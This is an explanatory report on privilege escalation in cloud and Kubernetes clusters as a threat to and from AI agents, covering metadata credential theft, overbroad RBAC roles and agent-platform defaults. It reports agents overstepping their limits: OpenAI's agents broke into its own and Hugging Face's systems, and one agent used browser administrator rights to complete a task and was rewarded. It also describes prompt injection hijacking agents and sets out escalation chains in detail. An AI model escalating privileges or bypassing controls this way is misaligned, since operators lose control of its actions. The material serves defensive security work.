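# Cloud and Kubernetes privilege escalation as a threat model for AI agents on shared infrastructure

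## How training jobs and agents share clusters and credentials

Privilege escalation means getting more access to a computer system than its owners meant to give. Organisations that train or test AI models usually control access through the permission system of a cloud provider, which rents out machines and storage, and through Kubernetes, the standard system for running programs across many machines. Training jobs and AI agents both run on the machines these systems control. Agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can take actions such as executing code. Because several teams and workloads use the same machines and services (shared infrastructure), an intruder who gets into one job may find a way into others, and sometimes a way to control everything.

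A cluster is a group of machines, called nodes, that Kubernetes manages together. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy*, sharing a cluster among teams saves money and is simpler to administer than giving each team its own. The page lists security first among the drawbacks. AI work strengthens the case for sharing because it needs specialised processors, which are expensive to leave idle.

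### From a request to a running pod

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an agent can repair a faulty program. The researcher's software sends a request to the API server of a Kubernetes cluster, which receives instructions about what the cluster should run. The API server is part of the control plane, the group of programs that manages the cluster. Another of these programs, the scheduler, picks a node for the job. On that node, a program called the kubelet keeps the job running, using software called a container runtime to run the containers.

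A container holds a program together with the libraries it needs. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, consists of one or more containers on the same node. The agent in this example gets a pod with a command line, a Python interpreter and a copy of the faulty program. The language model often runs elsewhere and sends commands to the pod, reading the output of each before choosing the next, until it reports that the program is repaired or runs out of time.

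All ordinary containers on a node share one kernel, the core of the operating system, even though a pod looks like a separate computer from the inside. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so Kubernetes' maintainers class containers as the weaker barrier. An attacker who breaks out of a container can reach the host machine and its processes and files.

Pods, stored credentials and most other objects in a cluster sit in namespaces, which work a little like folders. A team or a single workload typically has its own. Two namespaces can contain objects with the same name, and administrators can limit a person's or a program's permissions to one namespace. By default, though, every pod can contact every other pod in the cluster, even across namespaces, and the traffic is unencrypted. Administrators can use network policies to restrict which pods can communicate, but without a networking plug-in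 that supports them, Kubernetes accepts the policies and doesn't enforce them.

### Two permission systems

Software in a cluster acts under a service account, an identity for programs rather than people. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, each namespace has a default service account, which a pod gets unless someone assigns it another. Kubernetes also puts a token, a credential that proves the account's identity, into the pod unless someone turns this off. Before version 1.22 these tokens did not expire; newer ones are short-lived, and Kubernetes replaces them automatically. Their lifetime depends on the installation. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service it is nominally one hour, but Amazon has the API server accept a token for up to 90 days so that older client software keeps working. A token stops working sooner if its pod is deleted, because the API server also checks that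 the pod still exists.

The default account can do almost nothing beyond looking up which API calls exist. A pod becomes interesting to an attacker when someone has granted its account more permissions, which is done through role-based access control (RBAC). A role is a list of permitted actions, such as reading secrets, which are the objects where Kubernetes stores passwords, tokens and keys. A binding attaches the role to a user, group or service account and determines where the permissions apply. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* gives the example of a user who holds a secret-reading role through a binding in the "development" namespace and can read secrets only there. A cluster-wide binding, which differs by a line or two in the configuration file, would let holders of the same role read every secret in the cluster.

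Kubernetes RBAC permissions are additive and there are no deny rules, so the only way to fix an overly broad grant is to find and remove it. An identity that holds the built-in cluster-admin role across the whole cluster can take any action on any object in it.

The cloud provider's identity and access management (IAM) system, which is separate from Kubernetes' own access controls, governs the cloud account in which the cluster runs, including storage, databases and the virtual machines themselves. The most important element of IAM here is the cloud role, a named set of permissions that a machine or program can take on. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, a role is for anyone who needs it, unlike a user account, which belongs to one person. It has no password or permanent key, only temporary credentials for each session. Google Cloud calls its nearest equivalent a "service account", which is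 easy to confuse with a Kubernetes service account.

The agent's task now needs a test file from cloud storage, but its pod has only a Kubernetes identity and must get a cloud one. In *Make IAM for GKE easier to use with Workload Identity Federation*, Thomas and Liu list two crude methods for GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes. A team can export a key and store it as a secret for the pod, or it can let the pod use its node's identity. With the second method, other pods on that node may be able to use the identity too.

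Google now recommends exchanging a Kubernetes token for a cloud token, and Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes the steps. Software in the pod requests a cloud token from the instance metadata service, an address where programs on a cloud machine can get temporary credentials and facts about the machine. A Google component on the node intercepts the request and gets a signed token from the API server identifying the pod's service account. Google's token service then exchanges this for a cloud token, which lasts an hour by default. AWS offers two arrangements with much the same effect.

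The exchange usefully eliminates permanent keys, but it also links the two permission systems. An intruder who takes over such a pod also gets its service account's cloud permissions, according to *Kubernetes Runtime Threats Explained*, an overview from the security trade publication SC Media. Those permissions can be broader than the pod needs. Under the older of the two AWS arrangements, for example, every pod that uses a role receives all of the role's permissions.

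Google Cloud treats workloads in different clusters of one project as the same workload if their namespaces and service accounts have the same names. Google warns that an untrusted team with its own cluster in the project could therefore gain another team's cloud access. Administrators can prevent this by putting such clusters in separate projects, keeping the names distinct, or restricting each grant to particular clusters.

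### Why AI work strains the design

Companies write or at least choose most of the business software they run on a cluster, so they have little reason to expect hostile code. For untrusted code, Kubernetes' maintainers recommend a sandbox, an environment meant to confine whatever runs in it, and advise operators to assume that the workload is malicious. They give the example of a website system that lets customers upload scripts.

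An agent's pod routinely fits that description. The model writes code and runs it seconds later, usually before any person has read it, and it may install packages written by strangers. Training and evaluation jobs load datasets from outside, and someone can craft a data file that makes the program opening it misbehave. For planning purposes, AWS's *Tenant Isolation* assumes that tenants (the teams or customers who share a cluster) run untrusted code if they deal directly with the API server. An AI research cluster probably deserves the same assumption, even when all of its tenants are colleagues.

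Until July 2026, OpenAI ran its training and evaluation workloads in an environment called "container-as-a-service". That month, its agents broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI described the environment in a technical report on these events. Each run got its own isolated container, which usually included a command line, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, presumably so that code inside could not rewrite the network rules. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access or no tools at all, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

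To let agents install software without direct access to public registries on the internet, OpenAI's design had containers fetch packages from internal mirrors, including a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. This was also supposed to make the service more reliable. Workloads that needed web content could go through a cache with centrally enforced rules. The controls had to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and visits to prohibited destinations, and let OpenAI trace network activity back to the model responsible.

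Much of this is sensible, but the intermediary package service was a weak point. Many workloads could reach it, and by design they logged in with the same credential. This worked against the aim of tracing activity, because a log entry under a shared credential isn't enough by itself to identify which workload made the request. It also made the containers less separate than they looked, since they all had the same rights on the package service. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new research workloads and now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

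### Threat models and escalation chains

OpenAI says the old rules balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. A threat model makes such an understanding explicit by listing what is worth protecting (the assets), who might attack, where an attack could begin (the entry points), and where requests or data cross from a less trusted part of the system into a more trusted one (the trust boundaries).

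The assets on a shared AI cluster include model weights, private datasets, source code, computing time and credentials. Credentials are among the most important because they give access to the others. An attack can begin with a package, a dataset, a leaked token or code that an agent writes. Trust boundaries lie between a container and the node's kernel, between a pod and the API server, and between the cluster and the cloud account. Shared services such as a package mirror create another boundary, which is easy to overlook because the service looks like routine infrastructure.

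*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the attacker along four dimensions. The attacker's position may be outside the system, inside it with legitimate but limited access, or upstream in the supply chain of models and tools. Their knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to full access. Their goal may be to extract data, alter what the agent does or disrupt it. Persistence is whether they make a single attempt or run a long campaign.

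An escalation chain is a sequence of steps, each using access gained in the one before, that ends in much greater privilege. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went from running code in a single Hugging Face pod to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A chain can include lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system to another at a similar level of privilege. Attackers do this because the next system may hold better credentials. The blast radius of a compromised workload or credential is everything an attacker can reach from it.

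The weaknesses in a privilege escalation chain need different fixes. A software flaw is an error in a program, usually fixed by a patch from the program's maintainer. A misconfiguration is a setting or permission that works as designed but grants more access than it should. The organisation has to find and change it, because there is no software error to patch. An exposed credential is a valid key, token or password stored where the wrong party can read it. Someone has to revoke it, because any copies will still work after the original is deleted.

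An attack chain can combine different kinds of weakness. One Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2022-0492, could let a process in a container run commands on the host. According to SC Media, this worked only if the container already had privileges that a hardened pod lacks. A team that scored the flaw and that misconfiguration separately might well have given both a low priority. After its own incident, OpenAI also came to the view that agents combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that reviewers may miss when they assess each weakness alone.

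The categories also sometimes overlap. SC Media lists a service account token in a pod that never calls the API server as a common problem. The token is an unnecessary setting that becomes an exposed credential once an intruder gets into the pod.

### Who or what is attacking

In the most familiar case, a person decides to attack and uses AI agents for speed and persistence. OpenAI expects human attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents and advises companies to treat this as a credible near-term threat. Such an attacker usually starts outside the system and has to get in through a flaw or a credential that someone left exposed.

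Agents read web pages, files and tool output, and a language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text. An attacker who plants instructions in a document may therefore get the agent to carry them out, a technique known as prompt injection. Chu traces the problem to agents trusting their sources in the wrong order. An agent should trust its developer most, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and material from its environment least, but most implementations in effect treat that material as highly trustworthy. The attacker needs no account on the cluster, because the hijacked agent already has a pod, a token and a cloud role there, and these are enough to begin with.

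An agent can also exceed its authority without any attacker involved, when it finds the intended route to a legitimate task blocked and takes another that its operators never authorised. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to edit a post on a test social media site so that it showed a particular time, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to change the post. It then received a reward for success, which can make such behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents often turned to out-of-bounds methods as they worked on a task for longer.

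This last attacker fits awkwardly into existing schemes. Chu's list of actors runs from the developer to the environment and includes other agents, but it omits the agent itself, even though Chu lists reward hacking (earning a reward by unintended means) as a threat. An agent that oversteps is trying to finish its task, and it breaks into systems as a means to that end. It need not intend to steal data or cause an outage.

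The API server accepts a valid token from the program that should have it, from a hijacked agent, or from an intruder who has copied it and can reach the server. It checks the token's signature, its expiry, whether the pod tied to it still exists, and whether the token lists this server as its intended recipient. RBAC then limits the request to the permissions already granted to the account, which are the same in all three cases.

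## Instance metadata as a source of cloud credentials

For its first decade, the instance metadata service on Amazon's cloud machines required no credential, whereas the Kubernetes API server requires a token for most requests from a pod. Any program on a machine could obtain temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role by requesting them. Amazon chose this design deliberately, and it was an improvement on the previous arrangement.

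A program that reads files from cloud storage has to prove its identity to the storage service. If the machine doesn't supply credentials, developers have to write a permanent key into the program or copy one onto every machine. These keys easily end up in code repositories and backups. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the metadata service removed this problem by supplying temporary credentials that change frequently. Only software running on the machine can reach the service's address.

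In effect, running on the machine counts as proof of identity, which is reasonable when the machine runs only one application.

### From one machine to every pod

A Kubernetes node may run dozens of pods for several teams, but the original metadata service doesn't distinguish between pods. A pod's request appears to come from the node, so the service returns credentials for the node's cloud role.

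Nodes need a cloud role for their own work. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, they use it to fetch container images and to give pods network addresses. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide for EKS customers, warns that the usual permissions effectively let every pod on a node pull images and attach or detach network interfaces. An agent fixing a bug needs none of these permissions. Private images are worth stealing because they contain a company's software. If a team adds storage permissions to the node's role for one pod, every other pod on the node gets them too.

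Kubernetes permissions can't stop a pod from getting the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, because RBAC only governs requests to the API server and a metadata request never goes there. Even if an administrator removes a pod's service account token and all its Kubernetes permissions, the pod may still be able to act as the node in the cloud. The cloud's IAM system checks what the node's role may do but has no information about which pod is using it, so a pod may get the node's access even when both systems enforce their rules correctly.

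Credentials from instance metadata can also give access to the cluster. EKS maps the nodes' cloud role to a Kubernetes group so that new nodes can join, which gives the role some permissions inside Kubernetes. On some platforms, the metadata can include kubelet credentials, according to SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*.

Giving a pod its own cloud identity doesn't necessarily stop it from using the node's. On EKS, software in such a pod tries the pod's identity first, but AWS says the pod can still inherit the node's permissions unless someone blocks its access to the metadata service. A program that works normally may never use the node's identity, but an intruder would look for it, and so might an agent after a storage service refused its first request.

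### The Capital One breach

The best-known theft of metadata credentials is the Capital One breach, which didn't involve Kubernetes or AI. In July 2019 the FBI arrested a former Amazon employee for stealing the data of more than 100 million people from the American bank. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) reconstructed the method from interviews with almost a dozen security experts, one of whom had details of the investigation.

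Capital One ran an open-source web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website, on an Amazon machine. A configuration mistake let an outsider relay requests through the firewall to the metadata service. In this type of attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker who can't reach an internal service directly tricks a server that can into sending the request. The metadata service received a request from its own machine and returned the firewall's credentials.

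Those credentials were useful because Capital One had given the firewall's role permission to list and read everything in its storage, though a firewall has no obvious reason to read those files.

The attacker had built a tool that scanned Amazon accounts for misconfigurations, and she used them to take data from more than 30 organisations and to mine cryptocurrency on some of their accounts. A jury convicted her of seven federal crimes in June 2022, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Capital One paid an $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million.

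### What the providers changed

In November 2019, less than four months after the arrest, AWS released a second version of its metadata service. In this version, a program must first open a session, using a different kind of request from the one that fetches an ordinary web page, and then include the session's token in every metadata request. An attacker can usually get a misconfigured firewall to forward simple requests, but not the kind that opens a session. PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* connected the new version to the kind of firewall mistake behind the Capital One breach. Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in metadata requests.

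Sessions offer much less protection against an AI agent. An agent with a command line can already run code on the machine, so it doesn't need to trick a server and can open a session as easily as any other program. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* likewise says that requiring version 2 is not enough protection against pods in general.

For pods, the more important change was the hop limit, which controls how many network steps the response carrying the session token may travel. With a limit of one, the token reaches only programs on the node's own network. An ordinary pod has a separate network inside the node, one step further away, so it never receives the token. This works only if the node also refuses version 1 of the metadata service, which uses no token. AWS notes that software in a pod may give up waiting for a session and fall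 back to version 1.

AWS had intended the hop limit to stop machines from forwarding the token, but it also caused trouble for legitimate software in containers. In August 2020, AWS raised the limit to two on new and updated EKS node groups, according to its *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020). The change let applications in pods use the more secure version of the metadata service, but it also let any other code in a pod use it to get the node's credentials.

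The third change was to give pods cloud identities. Google's token exchange is stricter than the arrangement AWS introduced in 2023, because it cuts ordinary pods off from the machine's original metadata service. AWS leaves that service in place but adds labels to each session, including the names of the pod, its namespace and its cluster. Administrators can write cloud permissions that depend on these labels, so two pods that share a role can have different access.

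Version 1 of the metadata service is still in use. BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata via SSRF* describes an attacker who spent two weeks in March 2025 looking for websites on Amazon machines that could be made to return credentials from it, much as Capital One's firewall had been.

### Today's defaults

Whether a new pod can obtain its node's credentials depends on the provider and on how someone created the cluster.

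On EKS, nodes running Amazon's current operating system, Amazon Linux 2023, require version 2 of the metadata service. AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023* gives a default hop limit of one for node groups that AWS manages, so ordinary pods can't get the node's credentials. If the customer supplies a custom machine image through a launch template (a saved set of options for starting machines), the default is two and pods can get them. AI teams may well do this, since they often want images with particular processor drivers. In EKS Auto Mode, where AWS runs more of the cluster, the limit is one and customers can't change it.

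AWS's ordinary virtual machines are less strict and accept both versions of the metadata service if nobody has set a preference for the machine, the account or the image (AWS, *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*). AWS has narrowed this default for newer hardware. InfoQ (2023) reported AWS's announcement that new machine types would support only version 2 unless the customer enabled version 1.

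Google has two kinds of managed cluster, Autopilot and Standard. Google Cloud says pod-level identity is always on in Autopilot clusters, but customers have to enable it in Standard clusters. Without it, pods have full access to the node's metadata server, according to a security benchmark that Trend Micro reproduces.

Microsoft's default is the most open. Every pod in an Azure Kubernetes Service cluster can reach the metadata service, according to Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)*. Customers can turn on a block, but it is a preview feature that Microsoft says isn't meant for production. It also can't run alongside several Microsoft add-ons, including the Azure Machine Learning extension and a tool for running AI models. Yet Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster security and upgrades in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* advises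 customers to use network policies to block pods from reaching the metadata service.

On all three clouds, pods that share the node's network are exempt from these restrictions. Kubernetes allows this sharing for tasks such as managing the network, and it gives a pod the same network access to the metadata service as the node has.

### An agent with Google's identity

A customer who runs agents on a provider's managed platform has no nodes to configure, but the agent still runs on a machine with an identity. In the 2026 paper *Double Agents*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what that identity could do on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. The researchers built a test agent with Google's development kit and deployed it on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. They gave it a tool that requested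 credentials from the metadata service whenever someone called the agent.

The credentials belonged to a "service agent", an account (not an AI agent) that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use resources in a customer's project. The researchers had not chosen this account or given it any permissions, but by default it could list and read all the data in every storage bucket in the project.

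It also had access to Google's own resources. From repositories that an ordinary customer account couldn't open, the researchers downloaded container images that form the core of Google's agent-hosting software, and found others they hadn't known about. In the separate Google-managed project where the agent ran, they found deployment files that named internal Google storage.

The service agent couldn't read the restricted internal bucket named in those files, and Google confirmed that the agent couldn't alter the production images. Altering them would have been far more serious because other customers depend on them. The token's scopes limit which Google services it can be used with. They covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't edit them. But the account also needed permissions for those services, and by default it had none.

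Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. Google has changed the deployment process since the test, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 reports no reduction in the default permissions.

The test is limited because the researchers wrote and deployed the malicious agent themselves. Someone who can deploy code in a company's project is already trusted to some degree, and Unit 42 did not show an outsider taking over a benign agent. The study still matters for agents that run code or install other people's packages, because hostile code inside one could make the same request. A second study, XM Cyber's *Double Agent*, suggests that an attacker may need less access to start with. It found that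 a user with limited rights in Vertex AI could take over service agents with permissions across the whole project. In one case the user needed only the right to view a cluster running Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines.

### Vulnerability or intended behaviour?

These cases are hard to classify. In the Vertex AI test the customer had configured nothing, so "misconfiguration", which suggests that the customer chose a bad setting, does not fit well. The metadata service returned the identity assigned to the workload, and Google had documented that identity's permissions. A customer who reviewed only the permissions they had granted would have found nothing wrong.

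Security researchers tend to call this kind of exposure a vulnerability. Datadog uses the word for pods that can obtain their node's credentials, and Unit 42 calls broad default permissions for agents a security flaw "by design". Evan Johnson, then a security manager at Cloudflare, made a similar case against AWS after the Capital One breach. Krebs on Security quotes his complaint that SSRF was common and well known, yet AWS had built no mitigations into its platform. Many customers lacked the specialised knowledge to defend against it.

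Amazon rejected this. It said a misconfigured firewall had caused the intrusion and the metadata service had not caused it in any way. It also listed tools that customers could have used to reduce permissions or detect the theft. AWS still called version 1 "fully secure" when it released version 2, in an announcement quoted in *Defense in depth against SSRF vulnerabilities with the EC2 Instance Metadata Service* (inks, 2019).

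The providers also have a practical argument, which is that existing software depends on the metadata service. AWS warns that requiring version 2 will break any program that still uses version 1. Johnson conceded that the fix he wanted could cause compatibility problems. The hop limit caused such problems in 2020.

Amazon was right that a correctly configured firewall would have stopped the Capital One breach. A narrower role would have stopped it too, and version 2 very probably would have. Identifying the cause doesn't settle who should fix the problem, but the critics seem to have the better argument on that question, because a provider can change a default once for every new cluster, whereas thousands of customers would each have to discover the risk and correct it. Compatibility is a good reason to leave old clusters alone but a much weaker one for new clusters, and AWS has in effect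 accepted this by fixing the hop limit in Auto Mode.

"Misconfiguration" is still the more accurate word, if it includes settings the provider chose. There is no faulty code to patch, and safer defaults usually don't apply to existing systems. New account-wide settings on AWS don't change running machines, and enabling pod-level identity on a Google Standard cluster doesn't change its existing node pools. Until someone updates those node pools separately, their pods can keep using the node's identity.

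## Service accounts with more permission than the workload needs

A pod that can't reach its node's cloud credentials still has its own service account, and that account's permissions may be enough to take over the cluster. Many administrators would let a job launcher create pods, but in the wrong namespace that permission gives it nearly the same power as a cluster administrator, which few would knowingly grant.

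### Permissions that amount to administrator rights

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists eleven kinds of permission that can give an account more access than its role suggests. They include permission to create pods, read secrets, issue tokens for other accounts and change permission bindings, all of which have ordinary uses.

Software that launches training jobs needs permission to create pods, as do deployment pipelines. Whoever creates a pod also chooses which service account it runs under and which of the namespace's secrets it receives. *KubeKeeper*, by Rostamipoor, Sadeghi and Polychronakis, points out that RBAC controls who may create a pod but not these choices. An account that can create pods therefore has, in effect, the permissions of every service account in the namespace, even if it can't read secrets directly. If the cluster also allows privileged pods,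 which run with few of the usual restrictions, the account can take control of a node. Kubernetes' maintainers consider boundaries within a namespace weak and recommend separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust. But Rostamipoor and colleagues reviewed 54 clusters and found secrets misplaced in the default namespace in 88% of them.

Some programs need to read secrets. The software that receives a cluster's web traffic, for example, needs the encryption keys of the websites behind it. The danger is that it can also read other secrets, which may include tokens for more powerful accounts. Kubernetes has separate permissions to "get" a secret and to "list" secrets, but listing returns the contents of every secret listed, not just the names.

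*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) notes that a privilege that is harmless in one namespace may be catastrophic across a cluster. By default, ingress-nginx, which handles web traffic in more than 40% of clusters, can read every secret in the cluster. Rostamipoor and colleagues describe a flaw that, under certain conditions, could have let an outsider run code in ingress-nginx and obtain all of those secrets.

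The kubelet requests tokens for the pods on its node, and some automation needs tokens for the accounts it acts for. An account with permission to request tokens can obtain a valid token for another service account and then do whatever that account can do. Its own list of permissions may look short, so a reviewer also has to check every account for which it can request a token.

Installers and tools that set up new teams need to change bindings to give new accounts their roles. Kubernetes normally prevents an account from granting permissions it doesn't hold, but the "bind" and "escalate" permissions override this safeguard. *JANUS* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a third-party management program that can create cluster-wide bindings and attach the cluster-admin role. An intruder who takes over the program can make its account a cluster administrator. Administrators can limit "bind"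 to named roles, so an installer that only grants a read-only role doesn't need permission to grant cluster-admin.

Some permission names are misleading. The "get" permission on the nodes/proxy resource lets an account run commands in every pod on a node, though its name suggests read-only access. The audit log doesn't record those commands. Kubernetes' maintainers strengthened their warning about this permission in January 2026.

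### The permission graph

A permission graph shows these indirect powers. Identities and resources are points, and each permission is an arrow from the identity that holds it to what the permission lets that identity use or become. An account's real power is everything it can reach by following the arrows, in any number of steps.

Suppose a cluster has four service accounts. Account A belongs to an AI agent and can create pods in the namespace of account B, which belongs to a job launcher. Account B can request tokens for any account in the cluster, including account C, which belongs to a software installer and can attach any role to any account. Account D is used for monitoring and can read a secret that contains a token for B.

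| Account | Arrow | Reaches cluster administrator? | After removing B → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (agent) | A → B | Yes, through B and C | No |
| B (job launcher) | B → C | Yes, through C | No |
| C (installer) | C → administrator | Yes | Yes |
| D (monitoring) | D → B | Yes, through B and C | No |

All four accounts can become cluster administrator, although only C has a permission that obviously leads there. If the job launcher needs tokens only for accounts in its own namespace, an administrator can limit its permission to that namespace. This removes the arrow from B to C, and only the installer can still become cluster administrator. Removing the arrow from A to B instead would stop the agent, but B and D could still become cluster administrator. If A also had a separate route to C, removing the arrow from B to C would not stop A, so the graph needs checking again after each change.

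A graph shows what an account could do but not what it has done. Li and colleagues point out that the configuration looks the same whether a permission is unused, used normally or exploited by an attacker, and that reading a secret leaves no trace there. Their detector combines the graph with records of what programs do on the nodes. It flagged about 14% fewer harmless items than the same detector without permission data, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 0.37 out of a possible 1. Removing an unnecessary permission looks much more dependable than trying to catch someone using it.

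### Powerful accounts on every node

The graph also depends on where pods run, because an attacker who breaks out of a container and controls the node can use the tokens of every other pod on that node.

In *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation*, Avrahami and Ben Hai (2022) of Palo Alto Networks studied how far an attacker could get with excess permissions on popular Kubernetes platforms. They first identified permissions that would let an attacker change access rules, obtain tokens, run code elsewhere or draw other pods onto a captured node. They then looked for these permissions in the infrastructure components of four Kubernetes platforms (from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat) and four networking add-ons (Antrea, Calico, Cilium and Weave Net).

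Powerful DaemonSets are a particular concern because Kubernetes copies them onto every node. An attacker who captures any node will find one there, but would need luck to land on the right node if the powerful pod ran on only one.

Palo Alto Networks' *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (2022) found that five of eight platforms (62.5%) put privileged credentials on every node under their default settings as of February 2022. Google's platform did so only with a particular networking option, which is presumably why it doesn't count as a sixth. The figure is a share of products, not of clusters or companies, and it doesn't measure how often anyone abused the credentials. In half of the eight products, the credentials were powerful enough for an attacker who escaped a single container to take over the whole cluster.

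Unit 42's *Mitigating RBAC-Based Privilege Escalation in Popular Kubernetes Platforms* suggests that the vendors responded well. Cilium and Red Hat removed permissions that their components didn't need, and Google moved sensitive work from the nodes to the control plane. Amazon and Microsoft had a harder problem because their components had to update the node they ran on, and Kubernetes could only grant that permission by letting every copy update every node. Both companies added a check on each request. Amazon's refuses the kind of change an attacker would need, while Microsoft's identifies the pod behind the request and refuses changes to any node other than the pod's own. Unit 42 reported that all the platforms had dealt with the problem, though one did so through an optional add-on, and warned that third-party software could bring it back.

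In *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023) scanned all 153 projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, and found risky excess permissions in 51. They also found affected applications in the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. Excess permissions that looked minor to the developers of two separate applications could together let an attacker gain cluster administrator access.

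Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled a node. In *EPScan*, Gu, Tan and colleagues (2025) considered that hard in practice and showed that control of one pod can be enough to take over nodes or harm other pods. Their tool compares what a program's code does with the permissions it requests, and it found excess permissions that an attacker could exploit in 50 of 108 applications. Rostamipoor and colleagues looked only at permissions that expose secrets and found them in 202 of 498 applications.

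The shares in these studies are all large, between a third and a half, which suggests that the 2022 repairs changed particular products but not how developers generally assign permissions. The results don't form a trend, because each study used its own sample and definition of excess.

### Default roles on two agent platforms

The cloud platforms that host AI agents have had similar problems. In January 2026, XM Cyber published findings on two of Vertex AI's service agents, which are accounts managed by Google.

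One overly permissive service account is the default identity of agents on Agent Engine, the hosting service in which Unit 42 found broad storage access. XM Cyber found that a user with permission to update an agent could run code under this identity and then read chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's storage. The update permission itself doesn't grant access to any of these.

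The other service agent is attached to clusters running Ray. Google's Vertex AI Viewer role, which is supposed to be read-only, includes two permissions for viewing these clusters. Those permissions also gave administrator rights on a cluster's main machine, where the service agent's credentials could be obtained. The service agent had permission to issue tokens for other service accounts, which would have given much wider access, but its token's scopes blocked this. Someone with the Viewer role could still read and change data in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

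Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. That answer is hard to accept when a viewing role lets its holder change data. XM Cyber advises customers to grant the two Ray permissions only to people who need access to the computing machines, and to restrict who may update agents.

The starter toolkit for Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for hosting agents, automatically creates a cloud role if the developer doesn't name one (AWS, *Runtime Permissions*). In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust reported that this default role could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and all credentials in AWS's secret store.

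Several AgentCore components accept the same roles, so developers could easily give this one to Code Interpreter, the component that runs code written by an agent. A gateway that connects an agent to other services may need stored credentials, but BeyondTrust argues that a code interpreter doesn't need them and is the component an attacker is most likely to trick into running something harmful.

In a separate study, Unit 42 examined the role that the toolkit generated. Its permissions covered agents and container images throughout the account, so one compromised agent could read or alter other agents' memories, invoke those agents, run code in any interpreter and download any team's images. The two studies list different permissions, perhaps because BeyondTrust worked from the documented role rather than a generated one. AWS told Unit 42 that these roles should never be used in production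 and added a warning to its documentation.

AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, but by mid-2026 it was warning that the policies this tool creates are also meant for development and testing. AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* gives a sample role for running agents that is much narrower than the one BeyondTrust described. The role has no general access to storage, databases or stored secrets, but it still lets an agent download every container image the account keeps in a region. AWS's older toolkit guide shows how to limit this to one repository.

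### Why people keep granting too much

Developers often don't know what a workload will need. AWS says that no single least-privilege policy suits every AgentCore project, because the permissions needed to deploy a project depend on what it contains. Rostamipoor and colleagues attribute much over-granting to the difficulty of writing precise rules for a large cluster that keeps changing. Sometimes Kubernetes has no permission narrow enough, as Amazon and Microsoft found with their node components.

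Broad defaults then spread as developers copy them. BeyondTrust found the toolkit's default role in other open-source examples, where a developer may never see AWS's warning. Similarly, Unit 42 traces powerful DaemonSets partly to a time when Kubernetes clusters were so open by default that limiting permissions hardly seemed worthwhile, and later developers followed that precedent.

An engineer with a deadline also has an obvious reason to grant too much permission and little reason to remove it later. A missing permission stops a job, which can be expensive for a training run. The job may compute for hours before it tries to save its first checkpoint (a copy of the partly trained model) and fails because it can't write to storage. An unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble until someone abuses it.

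Vendor figures suggest that most cloud identities have permissions they don't use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that identities used only 1% of their cloud permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) reports excess permissions for 99% of the cloud identities in a Unit 42 study. Palo Alto Networks only assumes that Kubernetes is similar, but it points out that excess permissions are hard to see there because Kubernetes has no central directory of identities to review.

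### Least privilege when the task is unknown

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires, which is difficult if nobody knows the job in advance. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. Summarising one project's open issues takes two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. A token limited to reading that one project would be safer, but it would fail if the user next asked for a code fix.

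Asking the user to approve each extra permission is an unreliable safeguard. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that malicious add-ons can exploit this habit. Agents can't be relied on to limit their own access either. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 544-scenario test in which six of eleven agents picked a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

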